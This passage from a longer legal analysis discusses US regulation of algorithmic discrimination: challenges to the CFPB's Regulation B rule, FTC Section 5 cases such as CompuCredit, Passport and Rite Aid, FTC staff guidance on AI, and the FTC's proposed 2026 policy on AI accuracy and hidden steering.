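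The fair lending groups suing the CFPB over its Regulation B rule argue that the agency reversed decades of guidance without good reason, exceeded its powers and failed to follow the required procedures. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) adds that they also challenge the appointment of the agency's acting director, which could invalidate the rule regardless of how the court interprets the act.

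The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) quotes one of their lawyers, Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center, as saying that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways" in financial products that use AI. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

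A victory for the plaintiffs could restore the old wording of Regulation B, but it would not make the CFPB or the FTC bring cases. Borrowers can sue under the act themselves, and courts must then decide what the act means. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. That decision weakens the authority of both the old rule and the new one.

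### The example under the new rule

Suppose the invented lender uses its zip-code model for personal loans in December 2026. Under the new Regulation B, it does not have to justify the 18-point gap or consider the model without zip codes. It can keep the zip codes even if its own staff have shown that dropping them would let it approve 100 more people from group B with almost no change in the default rate.

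The case now depends on why the lender used zip codes. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) explains that if its managers deliberately used them as a proxy to keep out group B, this is still disparate treatment. The gap could also be evidence of intent, since the Commission wrote in 2016 that large statistical disparities can help prove disparate treatment if neutral factors do not explain them. But a neutral factor explains much of the gap here, because zip codes help predict default.

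Intent is especially hard to find when a model learns from data. A court may be able to uncover a loan officer's motive for quoting higher prices to Black borrowers. But when developers give software hundreds of variables and it learns which ones predict default, zip codes may end up counting for a lot without anyone at the lender having decided that they should, so there may be no motive to find.

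The new rule preserves a rejected applicant's right to the specific reasons for the refusal. The Commission warned in 2016 that giving such reasons may be difficult when a decision depends on big data. If the lender tells an applicant that her zip code counted against her, she may suspect discrimination, but under the new rule even the approval rates for the two groups would not be enough to win her case.

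If the loan is a mortgage, the applicant can bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, and state law may also help her. The plaintiffs in the Washington case object to this difference between the two federal laws, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). The Federal Reserve still writes the equivalent of Regulation B for most car dealers, so the CFPB's change does not directly apply to them.

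The new policy may also make lenders less willing to test their models. Lenders often don't know their applicants' race, so analysts may estimate it from surnames and addresses. The FTC now calls that method "dodgy" and cites complaints about its high error rates for minorities. In this example, the method can also distort the measured gap, because the applicant's address affects both the lending decision and the guess about race. Some commenters on the CFPB's proposal asked whether lenders could lawfully keep using such estimates to check their own compliance.

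If a lender that finds a gap drops zip codes to approve more people from group B, at least ten people from group A will lose loans they would otherwise have received. Those applicants might argue that the lender changed its model because of race. It isn't clear that they would win, since the new model ignores race and treats every applicant by the same rule. But a cautious lender may prefer to keep the zip codes, which the new Regulation B allows as long as the lender isn't using them to exclude anyone on purpose.

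## Section 5 of the FTC Act and the AI guidance that followed

The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act cover particular kinds of decisions, such as whether to give someone a loan. Section 5 of the FTC Act covers most businesses and almost anything they do to consumers. If it forbids discrimination, it could apply to an online store that charges Black customers more for the same laptop, which the other two laws don't cover. But Section 5 does not mention race or any other protected characteristic, so the FTC has to show that a discriminatory practice is also deceptive or unfair.

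A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something important. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and that the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Because neither test depends on a protected characteristic, Section 5 could also help the low-income consumers Ramirez worried about.

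The exemptions matter most in lending. The FTC noted in 2016 that they cover banks, savings and loan institutions, and federal credit unions. The agency therefore cannot use Section 5 against a bank for using a biased model. The bank's exemption does not extend to a software firm that sells it the model.

### An undisclosed scoring model

The Commission's main example of deception was its 2008 suit against CompuCredit, which marketed credit cards to people with poor credit. CompuCredit had advertised that customers could use the card for cash advances but, according to the complaint, did not tell them that its scoring model would cut their credit lines if they did. The model also cut credit lines when people used the card for marriage counseling or at bars, pawn shops and massage parlors. CompuCredit settled and agreed not to mislead customers about matters such as the amount of credit available.

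The Fair Credit Reporting Act exempts a company that judges customers by its own dealings with them. Section 5 has no such exemption, so the case makes up for that weakness. But the FTC's deception claim was about the missing disclosure. A card company that told customers plainly that marriage counseling would count against them would not be deceiving anyone, and neither would a lender that was open about using a model with a disparate impact.

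### From fraud to discrimination

For unfairness, the Commission relied on cases against companies that had sold personal data to people who misused it. In *Sequoia One*, a 2015 case from Ramirez's time as chair, the FTC alleged that a data broker had sold payday loan applicants' Social Security and bank account numbers to businesses that were not lenders. One buyer took millions of dollars from the applicants' accounts. In *ChoicePoint*, a 2006 case, the FTC alleged that a company had ignored obvious warning signs and sold information about more than 163,000 people to identity thieves posing as legitimate customers.

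Such sales easily meet the conditions for unfairness, because people cannot stop a sale they don't know about and theft has no benefits to weigh against the harm.

The Commission extended this reasoning to discrimination, but more confidently in some parts of its 2016 report than in others. In the summary, it wrote that companies "must not" sell their analytics to buyers they know, or should know, have "fraudulent or discriminatory purposes." In the main text, the same ban mentions only fraud, and the Commission wrote that Section 5 "may also apply under similar circumstances" to discrimination, citing only its own 2014 study of data brokers. Under the report's compliance checklist, a company that knows its customer will discriminate should not sell, but one that only has reason to believe so should ask more questions.

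The cautious wording is easier to defend, because neither *Sequoia One* nor *ChoicePoint* involved discrimination. A biased model that predicts defaults well also benefits the lender, and the FTC would have to weigh that benefit against the harm. Even the firmest wording covers only a seller who knows, or should know, what the customer intends, so it does not cover a developer whose model disadvantages Black applicants without anyone intending it.

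### The staff posts of 2020 and 2021

Two later pieces of FTC guidance refer to the 2016 report. Andrew Smith, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote one of them, a post on the FTC's website titled *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* (Smith, 2020). He named all three laws, cited the report twice and repeated its four questions for companies.

Smith claimed less for Section 5 than the Commission had. He used it for deception, with CompuCredit as one of his examples, but not for discrimination, which he dealt with under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Title VII. He said the agency's staff examined a model for illegal discrimination by checking its inputs for protected characteristics and proxies, such as a person's census tract. Whatever they found, they also compared outcomes, such as the prices different groups paid for credit. If the model appeared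 to have a disparate impact, they went on to the rest of the test the Commission had described in 2016.

In the FTC's next post, in April 2021, agency attorney Elisa Jillson went much further, writing that the ban on unfair or deceptive practices would include "the sale or use of – for example – racially biased algorithms". The Commission had written only about selling to customers who would discriminate, and had said in its main text only that Section 5 "may" apply. Jillson included companies that use a biased algorithm themselves, and she did not say that they had to know about the bias.

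Jillson's example was a model that picks out likely buyers for a product by considering race, color, religion and sex. The seller benefits, but some groups may never see the offer. If the model did "more harm than good", she wrote, the FTC could challenge it as unfair. She also applied deception law to hiring software. If a developer promised "100% unbiased hiring decisions" from a tool built on data that lacked racial or gender diversity, the FTC could act against that promise even though it does not enforce employment discrimination law. However, a developer could avoid a deception claim by promising less.

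Jillson also named all three laws, and she listed the FTC's work on big data among the sources of her advice. This shows that the 2016 report had some influence on her post, but her broad claim about Section 5 does not come from it. In *FTC Outlines Approach to Discrimination in AI and Foreshadows Potential Enforcement*, lawyers at the firm Wiley connected the post to acting chair Rebecca Slaughter's priority of promoting racial equity through consumer protection.

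### The joint statements

In 2023 the FTC issued a joint statement on automated systems with the CFPB, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. According to National Law Review's *The Federal Trade Commission and Artificial Intelligence*, the agencies reminded industry that the FTC Act prohibits automated tools with discriminatory impacts. That reading is close to Jillson's position and stronger than the Commission's 2016 position.

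In April 2024, nine agencies took part in a new version, the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). They wrote that existing legal authorities apply to new technologies "just as they apply to other practices". The paragraph on the FTC names the FTC Act but not the two credit laws, and it does not mention the 2016 report or repeat the claim about discriminatory impacts. The CFPB's paragraph discusses the Fair Credit Reporting Act and lenders' duty to explain refusals.

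The agencies took the same general position that Ramirez took in Aspen, but this does not show that they got it from her. Each agency had its own statutes and its own reasons for wanting companies to know that those statutes covered AI.

### Passport and Rite Aid

The FTC tested the stronger reading of Section 5 in October 2022, in a case against Passport Automotive Group, a car dealer in the suburbs of Washington. The agency alleged that Passport had added unwanted fees to its advertised prices and had charged Black and Latino customers higher fees and financing costs, on average, than white customers. It argued that this discrimination violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and was also an unfair practice under Section 5. Passport settled, agreeing to pay about $3.3 million and set up a fair lending program.

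The case did not depend on an algorithm. The FTC also had little need for Section 5 to challenge the financing costs, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already covered them.

In December 2023, the FTC brought a case involving AI against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It alleged that between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers around the store, searched them or called the police, and in one incident stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. According to the complaint, false matches were more likely in stores in Black and Asian communities than in white ones. The FTC charged that Rite Aid had acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent such harm, including testing the system's accuracy. The settlement bars Rite Aid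 from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them.

The Rite Aid case is the better evidence for Ramirez's view, because neither credit law covers a store that watches its customers. But the FTC did not have to prove discrimination, because a false accusation of theft injures a customer of any race. The unequal error rates made the alleged harm worse.

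Since both companies settled, no court decided whether discrimination is in itself an unfair practice. In the closest ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB* (2023), a federal judge in Texas held that the CFPB could not use its power over unfair practices, which Congress had defined in words very similar to the FTC's, to police discrimination.

### Whether Section 5 is a discrimination law

Some FTC commissioners thought the agency should not bring these claims. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who later became chair, objected in 2024 in a case against another car dealer, Coulter Motor Company. He argued that Congress writes discrimination laws separately and that Section 5 is not one of them. In the laws on jobs, housing and credit, Congress specified which characteristics are protected and which dealings are covered. If Section 5 already banned discrimination throughout the economy, those limits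 would mean much less.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, and her Democratic colleagues had defended such claims in the Passport case. In their view, discrimination meets the conditions Congress set for an unfair practice. People who pay more because of their race suffer a substantial injury, which they cannot avoid because they cannot change their race. No benefit to consumers or competition outweighs that injury. Congress had also written Section 5 in general terms so that it could cover harmful practices that no other law named.

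Khan's side has the stronger argument when a company deliberately charges people more because of their race, since it is hard to see what benefit could justify that. Ferguson's objection is stronger against disparate-impact claims. The unfairness test has no rules for which groups to compare or how large a gap must be, so the FTC would have to borrow them from the discrimination laws Congress wrote.

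For now, the FTC will not bring disparate impact claims under Section 5. Its August 2026 decision to stop bringing them applies to every law it enforces.

### The proposed policy of July 2026

Under Ferguson, the FTC has proposed a different use of Section 5 against AI companies. The proposal stems from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that the order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Trump singled out a Colorado law that required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination.

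The FTC (2026) released its proposed policy statement on July 1, almost four months late, after a 2–0 vote. Like Ramirez, the commissioners applied an old law to a new technology. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), they reasoned that AI companies have told consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as possible. A company therefore misleads consumers if it steers its system toward some other goal without saying so. A chatbot's ordinary mistakes do not count as misleading, although a company may not mislead people about how often they happen.

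Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists some of the FTC's examples of hidden steering, including adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology and building in "equity" goals. A company can avoid liability by telling users about such goals, but a notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Obeying a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers is no defense, the FTC argues, because such a law conflicts with Section 5 and federal law overrides it.

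By then, Colorado had replaced its law, weeks before the original was due to take effect, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Moriarty writes that it measures AI systems against existing federal and state civil rights laws. The FTC still objects that the new law could make AI companies liable when their customers use their products to discriminate.

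That is a change from 2016, when the Commission told companies not to sell analytics to customers they knew would discriminate. The FTC now warns sellers about some efforts to prevent discrimination. It worries that a developer who is responsible for customers' discrimination will alter its model to prevent it. The two positions are compatible, since a company can refuse a sale without changing its model.

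### Objections to the proposal

Moriarty, who advised Khan at the FTC, thinks the argument for overriding state law is weak because the proposal applies to what companies say about their models, so a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing what it had done. He also cites *International Harvester*, a leading FTC case on unfairness, in which the Commission refused to treat a pure omission as deception because doing so would expand the concept "virtually without limits". The FTC now relies heavily on what AI companies have implied and failed to disclose.

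Keith Fentonmiller complained in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the FTC had not identified any false advertisement or deceived consumer. The agency does not have to find anyone who was deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) acknowledged in its comment, but it would still have to show in each case that the company made a material misrepresentation likely to mislead.

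Others objected on free speech grounds. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

Civil rights and consumer groups were more concerned about discrimination. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, accused the agency of treating any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy and a deception.

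An example in Smith's 2020 post supports the center's position on accuracy. A health care algorithm meant to direct help to the sickest patients had favored healthier white patients over sicker Black ones. Correcting it would make it better at directing help to the sickest, so the correction would not be deceptive even under the FTC's theory. The hypothetical lender from the previous section is a harder case because dropping zip codes slightly raised its default rate. If a lender had asked for the most accurate predictions and a software firm made that change without telling it, the FTC might call the change deceptive. The firm could protect itself by telling the lender.

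### Where the guidance stands

The FTC took comments until July 31, 2026, and does not appear to have adopted a final policy statement by early December. Even a final statement would carry limited weight. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by lawyers at BCLP, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

The FTC has removed at least three older AI posts by Khan's staff from its website, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*, which cites Wired. Smith's and Jillson's posts date from before Khan became chair, and Gizmodo does not say whether the FTC removed them too.

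The FTC no longer follows everything in the posts. Smith's advice on consumer reports, adverse action notices and honest disclosure still matches the statutes. But he also told companies to test their algorithms for disparate impact, partly because the FTC could sue them over it. The agency has since ruled out such suits. The FTC is now unlikely to act on Jillson's warning about racially biased algorithms unless the bias is deliberate.
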